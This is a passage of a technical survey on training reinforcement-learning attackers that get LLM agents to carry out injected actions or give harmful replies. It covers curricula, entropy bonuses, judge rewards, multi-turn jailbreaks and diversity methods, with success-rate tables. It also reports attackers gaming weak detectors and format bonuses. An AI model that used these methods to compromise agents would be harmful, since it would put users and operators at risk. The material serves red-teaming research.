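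Training on a weaker target first is not enough to prepare the attacker for a stronger one. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are both much easier to break than Luna, but only training on GPT-5-nano prepared the attacker for Luna. Skipping Luna before training on Terra was almost as bad as having no curriculum. Training on Terra also improved the attacker's results against Luna, so at least in this case the attacker did not lose its earlier skills.

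The attacks that Yin and colleagues show for one scenario suggest why GPT-4o-mini was a poor model to train against. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini told the agent to drop the user's task, and robust models have learned to resist text that openly contradicts the user. The attackers in the successful sequence kept the user's task and presented the injected action as part of it. The cruder approach works on GPT-4o-mini, so training against that model did not push the attacker to find another. This is a single scenario, but it resembles what happened when Prakash and Buvanesh trained on two-arm puzzles.

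The tests include the 180 scenarios used in training, which somewhat inflates the overall figures. Against Terra, the attacker trained with the full curriculum had an ASR@10 of 58.3% on those scenarios, 45.0% on new scenarios about daily life and 31.7% on new scenarios about shopping. Most of what it learned was therefore not specific to the training scenarios.

Yin and colleagues also report only one result for each sequence, with no repeated training runs. When successes are very rare, a lucky find early in training could change the outcome. The gap between 1.4% and 87.5% is too large to come from noise in the tests, but another run from GPT-4o-mini might have found better attacks.

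A curriculum requires a full training run for each target, plus tests between stages that use far fewer resources. If a developer wants to test the intermediate models anyway, some of the work in those runs is already needed, because each run produces an attacker for its own target.

### Reusing an attacker on a new target

An attacker trained with one curriculum may not need another for new targets. Yin and colleagues ran the attacker from the Terra stage, without further training, against six models it had never attacked. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD, was specially trained to resist adaptive injections. The untrained attacker had scored 0% against five of the six and 0.2% against the other, even with ten attempts.

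| New target | ASR@1, all scenarios | ASR@10, all scenarios | ASR@10, GitHub (used in training) | ASR@10, shopping (not used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 2.8% |
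| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% |

The attacker transferred to all six targets, but not equally well across scenarios. It did far better on the scenarios it had trained on than on shopping against GPT-6-Luna and GLM-5.3-flash, but about equally well on both against DeepSeek's model and SecOPD. An overall success rate can therefore exaggerate how well an attacker will do when both the target and the task are new.

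Even a modest success rate is useful as a starting point. Yin and colleagues continued training the Terra attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and its ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without any training on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to injection, the resulting attacker reached 73.9% against it, compared with 22.0% for the attacker that had not trained on version 1.2. A developer could therefore reuse an attacker from one release to the next, perhaps training it further each time.

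The attackers also worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark they had not been trained on. The attacker from the Luna stage reached an ASR@10 of 72.5% against Luna, and the one from the Terra stage reached 29.9% against Terra.

Earlier attackers transferred much less reliably. The attacker that Wen and colleagues trained on GPT-4o broke Gemini-2.5-Flash in 56% of tests but Claude-3.5-Sonnet in none. The one trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B broke the 70-billion-parameter version of that model in 99% of tests but GPT-4o in 11%. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. The attacker trained on Claude-3.5-Sonnet broke Claude-4-Sonnet in 36% of tests, while the one trained on Claude-4-Sonnet broke Claude-3.5-Sonnet in only 8%.

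A developer can aim for transfer from the beginning by training the attacker on many targets, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also started from a strong reasoning model. In their replica of a public contest, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when simply prompted to write one attack, so an attacker of that quality may not face a cold start. However, training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

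### Slingshot, a start with some successes

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) reports training an attacker called Slingshot from a cold start, without demonstrations or a curriculum. Slingshot is built on a 7-billion-parameter model and has no tools of its own. It talks to an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model and tries to get the agent to use its tools in ways the agent would normally refuse. Code checks whether the forbidden action took place.

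On 41 difficult test tasks, training raised the share of successful attempts from 1.7% to 67.0%. The expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3, but this comparison excludes tasks on which the attacker never succeeded in 100 attempts. The estimated chance of breaking a task within ten attempts, which better represents the whole set, rose from 15.0% to 80.4%.

Nellessen and Kachman use "cold start" to mean that they did no supervised training first, but their attacker still had successes to learn from. They made 100 attempts at each of 575 tasks with the untrained attacker and chose 70 training tasks on which it succeeded between 6% and 20% of the time. They then trained on groups of 16 attempts. If the success rates were the same at the start of training, between 63% and 97% of these groups were informative. By contrast, Yin and colleagues' untrained attacker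 never succeeded against Luna or Terra.

Selecting the tasks, which served as a kind of curriculum, took 57,500 attempts. The training run used about 118,000 more over 460 steps and 156 GPU hours. The test tasks were harder than the training tasks, but they were also filtered to include only those on which the untrained attacker had succeeded at least once. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can go from rare successes to frequent ones, but it doesn't show what happens on tasks where the attacker starts with none.

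Slingshot had two other kinds of help. Half of its practice was against a version of the agent with no special instruction to watch for security problems, which resembles RL-Hammer's easy target. It also received partial rewards from a language model judge that rated how coherent each attack was, whether or not it worked. These ratings helped but weren't essential, since the success rate still reached 58.5% in a run without them, where every failed attack earned zero. That run also allowed only one message per attack, though Nellessen and Kachman found that this made little difference elsewhere.

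Partial rewards can also teach an attacker the wrong goal. Wen and colleagues gave a small reward for writing an attack in the required format, even if it failed. The attacker learned to get the format right and neglected the attack itself. This danger is greatest in a true cold start, because only the format affects the reward. Zhang and colleagues gave failed attacks a similar bonus of 0.05 without apparent harm, but their attacker was already succeeding about half the time.

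Reusing Slingshot on other targets gave mixed results. It succeeded 57.8% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini was already easy to attack, since the untrained attacker with a plain instruction succeeded 40.7% of the time. Training made the attacker worse against GPT-5 Nano, where its chance of breaking a task within ten attempts fell from 15.4% to 3.1%. Starting with the untrained model would have given more successes to learn from when training an attacker for that target. The untrained attacker is therefore worth testing on a new target alongside any trained ones.

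### Choosing the next target

The test in Yin and colleagues' procedure checks only whether the attacker can succeed against the next target. GPT-4o-mini would have passed, and training on it went well, but almost none of the resulting attacks worked on Luna, the target after it. If GPT-4o-mini had been the only easy target available, this problem would have emerged only after a full training run. A check that requires less training is to save copies of the attacker along the way and occasionally try them on the next target. The crossovers that Wen and colleagues saw midway through training suggest that an earlier copy may sometimes be the better one to carry forward.

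A success rate above zero is also a weak requirement. Suppose that only one of 1,800 attacks across 180 scenarios succeeds. The attacker meets the requirement, but the estimated share of informative groups is only about 0.4%, or roughly one group for every 1,800 queries. The procedure would still choose this target over a slightly easier one on which half the scenarios gave informative groups. Setting a minimum share of informative groups, as the formal rule does, would avoid this.

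A team can also make the opposite mistake by following the rule too strictly. After seeing the untrained attacker fail against GPT-4o, it would have looked for another target first, even though joint training worked against GPT-4o. That would have been safer, but it might have required an unnecessary training run.

The success rate also depends on the scenarios used for the test. When Yin and colleagues tried their Terra attacker on GPT-5.6-Sol, at least one of ten attacks worked in 16.7% of the GitHub scenarios, but only 2.5% of the daily-life scenarios and 3.3% of the shopping ones. An attacker trained on the GitHub scenarios would have had far more successes to learn from than one trained on the other two. But those successes might come from a weakness that only the GitHub scenarios expose, and more training there could make the attacker narrower.

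Sometimes there may be no suitable target of intermediate difficulty. Yin and colleagues could choose from one developer's family of models, in which GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra were suitably spaced in difficulty. A team testing a new kind of defence may have only the undefended model and the defended one. It could try to make the target easier to attack, as Nellessen and Kachman did by removing a warning from the agent's instructions. Reducing the target's reasoning effort looks less promising. The Terra attacker's ASR@10 was 48.4% against Terra at low effort and 43.6% at high effort, so a low-effort Terra would have been only slightly easier to start with. A developer who has kept earlier training checkpoints of the target could use those, since they may be less robust in much the same ways, but none of these experiments tested this.

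## Learning from rare yes-or-no outcomes

An attacker can find a few successful attacks and still learn very little from them. Yin and colleagues used plain GRPO to train an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, with 15,000 queries to the target. After training, an average of 5% of its attacks worked across 13 benchmarks. An attacker trained with PISmith, using the same starting model, training examples and number of queries, reached 87%. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to two weaknesses of GRPO when successes are rare.

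### How rare successes go to waste

With GRPO, the attacker overfits to the few attacks that worked. GRPO raises the probability of every token in a successful text, including tokens that had nothing to do with the success. If the text happened to begin with a polite greeting, later texts will tend to begin that way too. As the texts become more alike, the attacker is less likely to find a better approach. Eventually nearly all the texts in a group get the same result, usually failure, and GRPO has no differences left to learn from.

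Entropy measures this narrowing. It is high when the attacker's next token is hard to predict and zero when the token is certain:

$$\mathcal{H}=-\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

Here p(v) is the probability that the next token is v. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.50 when the probabilities are 80% and 20%, and to about 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. In the run against Meta-SecAlign-8B, plain GRPO's entropy collapsed while its average reward stayed near zero.

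The other weakness is that failures take up too much of each update. The advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven failures have about −0.38 each, or −2.65 in total. Half of the update's weight therefore goes into making the seven failed texts less probable. This gives the attacker little guidance, because there are many other ways to fail. It may even undo some of the increase in the successful text's probability, since the same attacker wrote all eight texts and they probably share many phrases.

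### A bonus for staying varied

PISmith adds a bonus for entropy to the training objective. In its standard form, GRPO already includes something similar, because its penalty for moving away from the starting model has two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\mathcal{H}(\pi)+\mathcal{H}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first part rewards variety. The second is a cross-entropy, which grows when the attacker writes texts that are improbable under the starting model π_ref, so it pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model that hasn't been trained to break this target. Wen and colleagues dropped the whole penalty from RL-Hammer after finding that even a coefficient of 0.01 made attackers noticeably weaker. Yin and colleagues dropped only the second part.

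A plain entropy bonus would cause a different problem. When almost every attack fails, the reward has little influence on training, and the attacker can increase the bonus simply by choosing tokens at random. Its texts would then turn into gibberish. PISmith prevents this by switching the bonus off whenever entropy is above a cap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}=\begin{cases}-\beta(\bar r)\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) & \text{if } \mathcal{H}(\pi)<\mathcal{H}_{\text{cap}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

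Training minimizes this loss, and the minus sign means that higher entropy lowers it. Yin and colleagues set the cap at 0.5, roughly the entropy of the 80-to-20 choice.

The strength of the bonus, β, depends on the mean reward r̄ in the current training step:

$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\Big)$$

With the paper's settings, β is 0.01 when every attack fails and falls steadily to 0.001 as the mean reward rises to the threshold τ = 0.5. The attacker therefore has the strongest incentive to vary its texts when no attack has succeeded, and can concentrate on what works once about half succeed.

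### Extra weight for rare successes

PISmith's other change multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by a factor γ and leaves the failures alone:

$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\Big)$$

Here r̄ is the mean reward of the group. In the earlier group of eight with one success, r̄ is 0.125. With τ at 0.5 and γ_max at 5, the values that Yin and colleagues used, γ is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4. This raises the success's advantage from 2.65 to about 10.6 and leaves each failure's at −0.38, so the success has 80% of the group's total weight instead of half. The table shows how the factor shrinks as successes become more common.

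| Successes in a group of eight | Advantage of each success in plain GRPO | Multiplier | Advantage of each success in PISmith | Advantage of each failure in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 4 | 10.58 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 3 | 5.20 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 2 | 2.58 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The multiplier also changes which scenarios matter most. With plain GRPO, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 for a group with one success and 8 for a group with four. With PISmith, they add up to 13.2 and 8, so the attacker learns most from the scenarios it finds hardest.

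The extra weight pushes the attacker harder towards a single lucky text, which makes overfitting worse unless something else keeps the texts varied. It also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If the checker marks only one text in a group as a success, and that text actually failed, the attacker will move towards it four times as strongly as before.

### Which remedy did more

Yin and colleagues removed each remedy in turn and measured the share of single attacks that broke Meta-SecAlign-8B, averaged over the 13 benchmarks. The attacker reached 5% with plain GRPO, 9% with only the extra weight added, 57% with only the entropy bonus, and 87% with both. The extra weight therefore helps much only when the attacker keeps producing varied texts, as one would expect if the weight encourages overfitting.

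The plain GRPO run kept the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so dropping part of that penalty may explain some of PISmith's lead. Yin and colleagues also tested the separate remedies on only one target and do not report repeated training runs. But the 48-point gap between 9% and 57% is unlikely to come from chance alone.

They also compared PISmith with RL-Hammer, which gets its early signal from training on an easy target at the same time. On InjecAgent, single attacks had the following success rates.

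| Target | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 86% | 95% |

Plain GRPO did far worse than both other methods on the two hardest targets. PISmith's lead over RL-Hammer was small here, largely because RL-Hammer was already close to 100%. The gap was much wider across the 13 benchmarks, which mostly test question answering and summarizing, with PISmith at 87% and RL-Hammer at 48%. On one set of questions about long documents, where the user asks for only the answer, PISmith's attacks worked 61% of the time and RL-Hammer's 1%. PISmith also used half as many target queries in training, because it needs no second target.

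All these attackers received the same instruction, so the comparison is fair. But the instruction already suggested a general line of attack, so the results don't show how well any of the methods would work if the attacker had to find its own approach.

More varied training scenarios can help as much as a better algorithm. On AgentDojo, a PISmith attacker trained only on office tasks succeeded against GPT-5-nano with 24% of its single attacks. After Yin and colleagues added AgentDyn's GitHub scenarios to the training set, the rate rose to 52%. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, training on 300 examples of three kinds of task instead of 100 examples of one kind raised the average success rate from 87% to 99%. A wider set may include more scenarios in which the attacker succeeds early, and it also makes it harder for the attacker to rely on a trick that works on only one kind of task.

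### Asking a judge which failure came closer

PISmith makes better use of groups that contain a success but learns nothing about how to attack from groups without one. AutoInject tries to learn from those groups too. Chen and colleagues use its second model to judge which failed attack looked more promising.

AutoInject's attacker is a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It writes a short suffix, which the software adds to a standard injection. The judge sees the user's task, the action that the attacker wants, the new suffix and the best suffix so far. It reasons about the two suffixes and then gives a one-digit answer, 1 if the new one is better and 0 if not. The software reads off the probability that the judge assigned to the answer 1. This gives a number between 0 and 1 even when both suffixes have failed, and it goes into the reward:

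$$R=0.7\,r^{\text{sec}}+0.3\,r^{\text{util}}+w\,r^{\text{pref}}$$

The first term is for carrying out the injected action, the second is for finishing the user's own task, and the third is the judge's probability. The weight w starts at 0.8 and drops in steps to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.1 once the search has used half of its 260 queries. Chen and colleagues reduce it because the judge's probability should matter less once the attacker has real successes to learn from.

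On AgentDojo, AutoInject broke 58% of pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.49% against GPT-5-nano, while the best handwritten template broke 23.6% and 1.6%. This comparison favours AutoInject, which had up to 260 tries at each pair. A better baseline is a search that uses the same scores, including the judge's, but makes random changes to the best suffix instead of training an attacker. It broke 34% of pairs against Gemini and 4.8% against GPT-5-nano, so training the attacker worked considerably better than making random changes.

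Chen and colleagues also took AutoInject apart on AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training without the judge | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Judge without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against GPT-4.1-nano, an untrained attacker that kept trying broke 90.5% of the pairs, so training and the judge could add little. Against GPT-5-nano, the judge added 11.6 points when the attacker was being trained, but only 2 points when it was not. This suggests that the judge is useful mainly as a source of reward during training, and much less for picking the best suffix. The uncertainty is considerable, though, as the 95% confidence intervals for the versions with the judge (29% to 45%) and without it (19% to 33%) overlap.

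### When the judge misleads

AutoInject's judge doesn't receive the target's responses. It compares the texts and estimates which would work better on a model in general, so it can't account for a weakness peculiar to the target, and it may keep favouring a style that has already failed on that target many times. Some successful suffixes also look like nonsense. One of them, built around a repeated word from church liturgy, broke 70 of the 949 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect it came from the examples in the attacker's instructions. A judge that looked for persuasive writing would probably have ranked it low.

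GRPO amplifies small errors in the judge's probabilities. Suppose four attacks all fail, the agent finishes the user's task each time, and the judge's probabilities are 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. These differences may be pure noise, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which turns them into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would produce the same advantages, even though they are much further apart.

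For the same reason, lowering w reduces the judge's influence only in groups where the attacks differ in their real outcomes. When the other two terms are equal across a group, w multiplies both every difference and the standard deviation, so it cancels out. An attacker that has never succeeded can therefore be learning entirely from the judge even in the last half of the search, when w is only 0.1.

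Early in the search, the judge's score can also outweigh a real success. If the judge gives a probability of 0.1 to an attack that works but disrupts the user's task, the attack's reward at the start is 0.7 + 0.08 = 0.78. If the judge gives 0.7 to an attack that fails but leaves the task undisturbed, that attack's reward is 0.3 + 0.56 = 0.86. The failed attack then becomes the "best so far" with which the judge compares new ones. In the published pseudocode, it also keeps its old score after w has fallen. Late in the search, an attack that works but disrupts the task can score at most 0.8, so it wouldn't replace the failed one. Rescoring the "best so far" attack whenever w changes would fix this.

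These errors waste queries, but they do not inflate AutoInject's reported success rates, because AgentDojo's code checks whether the injected action took place. The risk of inflated rates is greater when a judge's score is also the final measure of success.

### Giving credit to parts of a long attack

A yes-or-no result also doesn't show which part of an attack mattered. GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage. In a conversation, an early message that had no visible effect at the time may have made the last one work. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) divides this problem in two with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy makes broad decisions and another carries them out.

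Their attacker tries to draw harmful replies out of a chatbot over several turns. The high-level policy takes the goal and the conversation so far as input and writes a short guide for the next message, such as a persona to adopt. The low-level policy takes the conversation and the guide as input and writes the message one token at a time. A separate network, called a critic, estimates how much harm the conversation is likely to produce later. An opening message that gets a harmless reply can therefore still receive credit if it usually leads to success a few turns later.

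The reward is a graded score. A guard model trained to recognize unsafe text estimates the probability that the target's reply is unsafe, and this probability counts towards the reward. This gives the attacker something to learn from when a reply is only slightly less safe than a refusal.

To divide the credit for a message among its tokens, Belaire and colleagues hide some of them and score the exchange again. The credit for token i is

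$$c_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{m\in M_i}\big[G(a)-G(a\setminus m)\big]$$

where a is the message, G is its score, and a∖m is the message with the tokens in m hidden. M_i contains every choice of one or two hidden tokens that includes i. The score combines the guard model's judgement with a measure of how closely the message follows its guide.

Hiding tokens in pairs matters when either of two tokens is enough to keep the score high. Suppose a message scores 0.9, still scores 0.9 if either token is hidden, and drops to 0.3 if both are. Hiding one token at a time would give neither any credit. If these are the only two tokens considered, including the pair gives each an average credit of (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3. To limit the work, the method considers only the tokens the guard model attends to most. Ten tokens would require 55 new scores, 10 with a single token hidden and 45 with a pair hidden.

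The method keeps the target's original reply and changes only the message that the guard model reads with it, so it needs no extra target queries. The credit is only approximate, because it measures how much a word affected the guard model's score, which may differ from how much the word affected what the target wrote.

Belaire and colleagues tested the attacker on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. When the target could see the whole conversation, the attacker got a harmful reply from GPT-5.4-mini within five turns in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for the best earlier method they tested. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rates were 62.5% and 41%.

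Training both levels worked better than training either one alone. In an easier setting, where the Llama model saw only the latest message, the full method reached 75.2%, compared with 40.7% for training only the high level and 47.0% for training only the low level, with an untrained high level. An attacker with no high level reached 31.2%. Crediting tokens in pairs also worked better than crediting them one at a time or spreading the reward evenly over the message.

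The choice of guard model also mattered. Attackers trained with either of two sizes of LlamaGuard 3 reached about 75%, and one trained with ShieldGemma reached 62.2%. Belaire and colleagues conclude that better guard models produce better attackers. The difference could also arise because some guards agree more closely with the judge used in the tests.

This approach is harder to use for prompt injection. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on a well-defined harm score, which many agent tasks lack. If code checks whether an agent sent a file, hiding a word afterwards cannot change the result. The agent would have to run again for each choice of hidden tokens. With ten tokens, this would add 55 queries to every attack.

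### Rewards that teach the wrong goal

Every added reward gives the attacker another way to score without breaking the target. Wen and colleagues gave their attacker a bonus for correct format because, without a format requirement, the attacker sometimes wrote extremely long and repetitive texts, or even random tokens. But the bonus led it to neglect the attack.

The bonus was small, but that gave little protection because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. Suppose all eight attacks in a group fail, and the four with the correct format get a bonus of 0.05. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.025, so the well-formatted attacks have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Four real successes would have produced the same advantages. If one attack instead succeeds and earns the full reward of 1, leaving four well-formatted failures and three badly formatted ones, the success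 has an advantage of +2.64, the well-formatted failures −0.31, and the badly formatted ones −0.47. The format bonus therefore has the strongest effect when no attack in the group succeeds.

Wen and colleagues solved the problem by giving a reward only when the attack both succeeded and had the correct format, so the attacker gains nothing from format alone. But a successful attack with a small formatting error also gets no reward, which makes rewarded successes even rarer at the start of training.

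In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared a bonus for well-formatted attacks with a penalty for badly formatted ones, and found no substantial difference in their first experiments. The bonus version gave 0 for a badly formatted attack, 0.2 for a well-formatted attack that failed and 1 for a success. The penalty version gave −0.2, 0 and 1. When a group contains no success, the two versions produce identical advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

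Those experiments also show how an attacker can exploit a checker. Padmakumar and colleagues trained each attacker for a single goal and rewarded it according to a detector from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. When the goal was to make the target write malware, the detector checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask for an unspecified script for security purposes, and the target often replied with ordinary code, which the detector counted as a success. Attackers also learned to copy an example from their instructions when they weren't penalized for it.

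A more precise detector would help, but building one for this goal may be impossible. A script that deletes protected files is routine when an administrator runs it and harmful when an intruder does, so the code alone is not enough to classify the script as harmful.

Padmakumar and colleagues then trained one attacker on 15 goals and replaced the detectors with a language model judge. For each goal, a large model wrote five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply, and the judge used them to decide whether the attack had succeeded. The attacks became more specific, and the researchers found no significant examples of the earlier tricks. They credit the variety of the judge's questions and the more detailed instructions to the attacker. Because they changed the goals, instructions and judge together, the experiment cannot show which change helped most.

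The attacker's success rate on the training goals rose from 33.9% to 85%. A larger judge measured this using the same questions that had determined the reward, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy those questions. The researchers also tested six new goals with garak's detectors, which were not used to train this attacker. The success rate on these goals rose only from 20.9% to 29.4%, partly because the attacker had never practiced them.

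The detectors also had faults. The malware detector missed code in PowerShell, a common scripting language, and counted as successes some replies in which the target refused the main request but supplied related code. For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training because the instructions had drifted away from what the detector checked for. An attacker could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still score zero.

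## Keeping the search from repeating one attack

A learned attacker tends to settle on one attack that works and stop producing others. This is called mode collapse, and it happens because training reinforces most often the successful attacks that the attacker already writes most often. Suppose two attacks, A and B, always succeed and everything else fails. At the start, the attacker writes A 2% of the time and B 0.2% of the time. A group of eight attempts then contains an A about 15% of the time and a B about 1.6% of the time, so training reinforces A roughly ten times as often. Once the attacker writes A almost every time, almost every group consists entirely of successes, so GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from and B stays rare. The problem is worse when rewards are scarce, because the attacker may have found only one working attack when reinforcement begins.

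The training objective does not penalize an attacker for repeating one attack. ASR@1 is the probability of writing A plus the probability of writing B, so an attacker that writes only A scores as well as one that alternates between them. But a developer needs to find both, because fixing A does not fix B.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, put the developer's problem formally. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best attacker restricted to one class of techniques, c. If a test uses only the classes in a set S, out of all classes C, then

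$$\min_{c\in S} R_c\;\ge\;\min_{c\in C} R_c$$

The test therefore overstates robustness unless S includes the target's weakest class. In a Google DeepMind test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique. The general attacker could also use that technique, but its search had not fully explored it.

RL-Hammer shows the same narrowing. Wen and colleagues found that a trained attacker often wraps every goal in nearly the same sentences, which could then be reused as a template without the attacker. Attackers trained from different random seeds settled on different patterns, one polite and another commanding. Training several attackers is therefore a simple way to find more failures, but each one requires a full training run, and two may find the same pattern.

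### Paying for new wording

An early remedy pays the attacker for novelty. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, the attacker maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

where z is the attacker's instruction, x the attack, y the target's reply and R(y) how harmful that reply is. The next two terms are the penalty for moving away from the starting model and an entropy bonus. The entropy bonus alone isn't enough, since an attacker could satisfy it by choosing at random among a few old attacks. The novelty rewards B_i fall whenever an attack resembles earlier ones. One compares short word sequences. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

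In tests on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model Dolly, this attacker drew toxic replies at least as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its attacks were more varied. However, the experiments measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, which are much the same quantities the attacker had been rewarded for improving.

Wen and colleagues checked whether such rewards produce attacks that a person would call different. They trained attackers with four diversity rewards and one combination of them. The four were based on two measures of textual similarity (BLEU and BERTScore), embedding similarity, and a language model's judgments. Lower numbers in the table mean an attacker's texts are less alike.

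| Diversity reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | Judge's similarity score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

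Every reward improved the measure it was based on, with almost no loss in success rate. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found that the strategy was still the same. The attacker trained on BLEU varied its capital letters and swapped words, while the one trained on embeddings put an irrelevant question in front of an otherwise unchanged injection. That trick also lowered the judge's similarity score from 0.96 to 0.01, so using a language model as the judge instead of a formula did not solve the problem. The target was easy to break, since the plain instruction already worked 31% of the time, so the attacker could add clutter without failing much more often.

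Padmakumar and colleagues had mixed results with their own diversity reward, which was higher for attacks unlike a fixed set from the untrained model. In one setup, the attacker became slightly less successful on its training goals, but more successful on new goals and more varied. In another, which had been the best setup without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. They weighted the diversity reward and the success reward equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights. Even in the good run, they saw no new features when they read the attacks. The design also has a loophole, because an attacker could earn the full diversity reward by repeating a single attack unlike those in the fixed set.

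### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 4, 4 and 2, and all other texts have none, the attacker should write them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. An attacker trained only to maximize reward could write one of the first two every time and still earn the highest possible reward.

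Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied this to toxic replies. Their reward for an attack x is

$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log p_{\text{tox}}(x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where p_tox is a classifier's probability that the reply y is toxic, and p_ref is the probability of the attack under the starting model, which favours natural text. Training minimizes

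$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\big(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

The loss is zero for every text when π(x) = R(x)/Z, which means the attacker samples each text in proportion to its reward. Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts, which can't be computed, so training estimates Z along with the attacker's weights. If the attacker writes a good attack too rarely, minimizing the loss raises that attack's probability, even if another attack already works every time. Training can also reuse attacks from a buffer, which makes the attacker less likely to forget those it found early.

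The results depend heavily on β and γ. If the classifier rates the replies to two attacks 90% and 45% likely to be toxic, then, ignoring p_ref, the attacker should write the first attack twice as often as the second at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it should write the first 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as often, which is close to mode collapse again. The naturalness term can skew the sampling just as much. Lee and colleagues list three attacks with nearly equal toxicity scores whose naturalness terms have logarithms of −83, −88 and −26. An attacker sampling in exact proportion would write the last one more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others.

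They reduced this sensitivity with a second stage. They kept all the attacks that scored above a threshold for both toxicity and naturalness, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, giving each the same weight. This took less than 5% of the total training time.

Flow networks still have this problem. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe them as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, which noisy rewards make worse. Their version compares attacks in pairs and trains the ratio of two attacks' probabilities to match the ratio of their rewards. Z cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

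The loss also works better with graded scores than with the yes-or-no results of agent tests. If a failed attack had a reward of zero, log R(x) would be minus infinity, so an engineer would have to give failed attacks a small positive reward.

### Retraining the target and restarting the attacker

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that flow-network attackers still concentrated on the kinds of harm that were easiest to elicit. Their remedy changes the target, so that an attack stops paying once the attacker has found it. In round m, the reward is

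$$R_m(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{target}_m}\big[p_{\text{tox}}(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

Sampling in proportion to this reward is also the theoretical optimum for ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model. The two approaches therefore differ less in their goal than in how well training reaches it. Yun and colleagues train with the flow-network loss and repeat three steps:

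1. Train the attacker against the current target, and save every attack that scores above a threshold.
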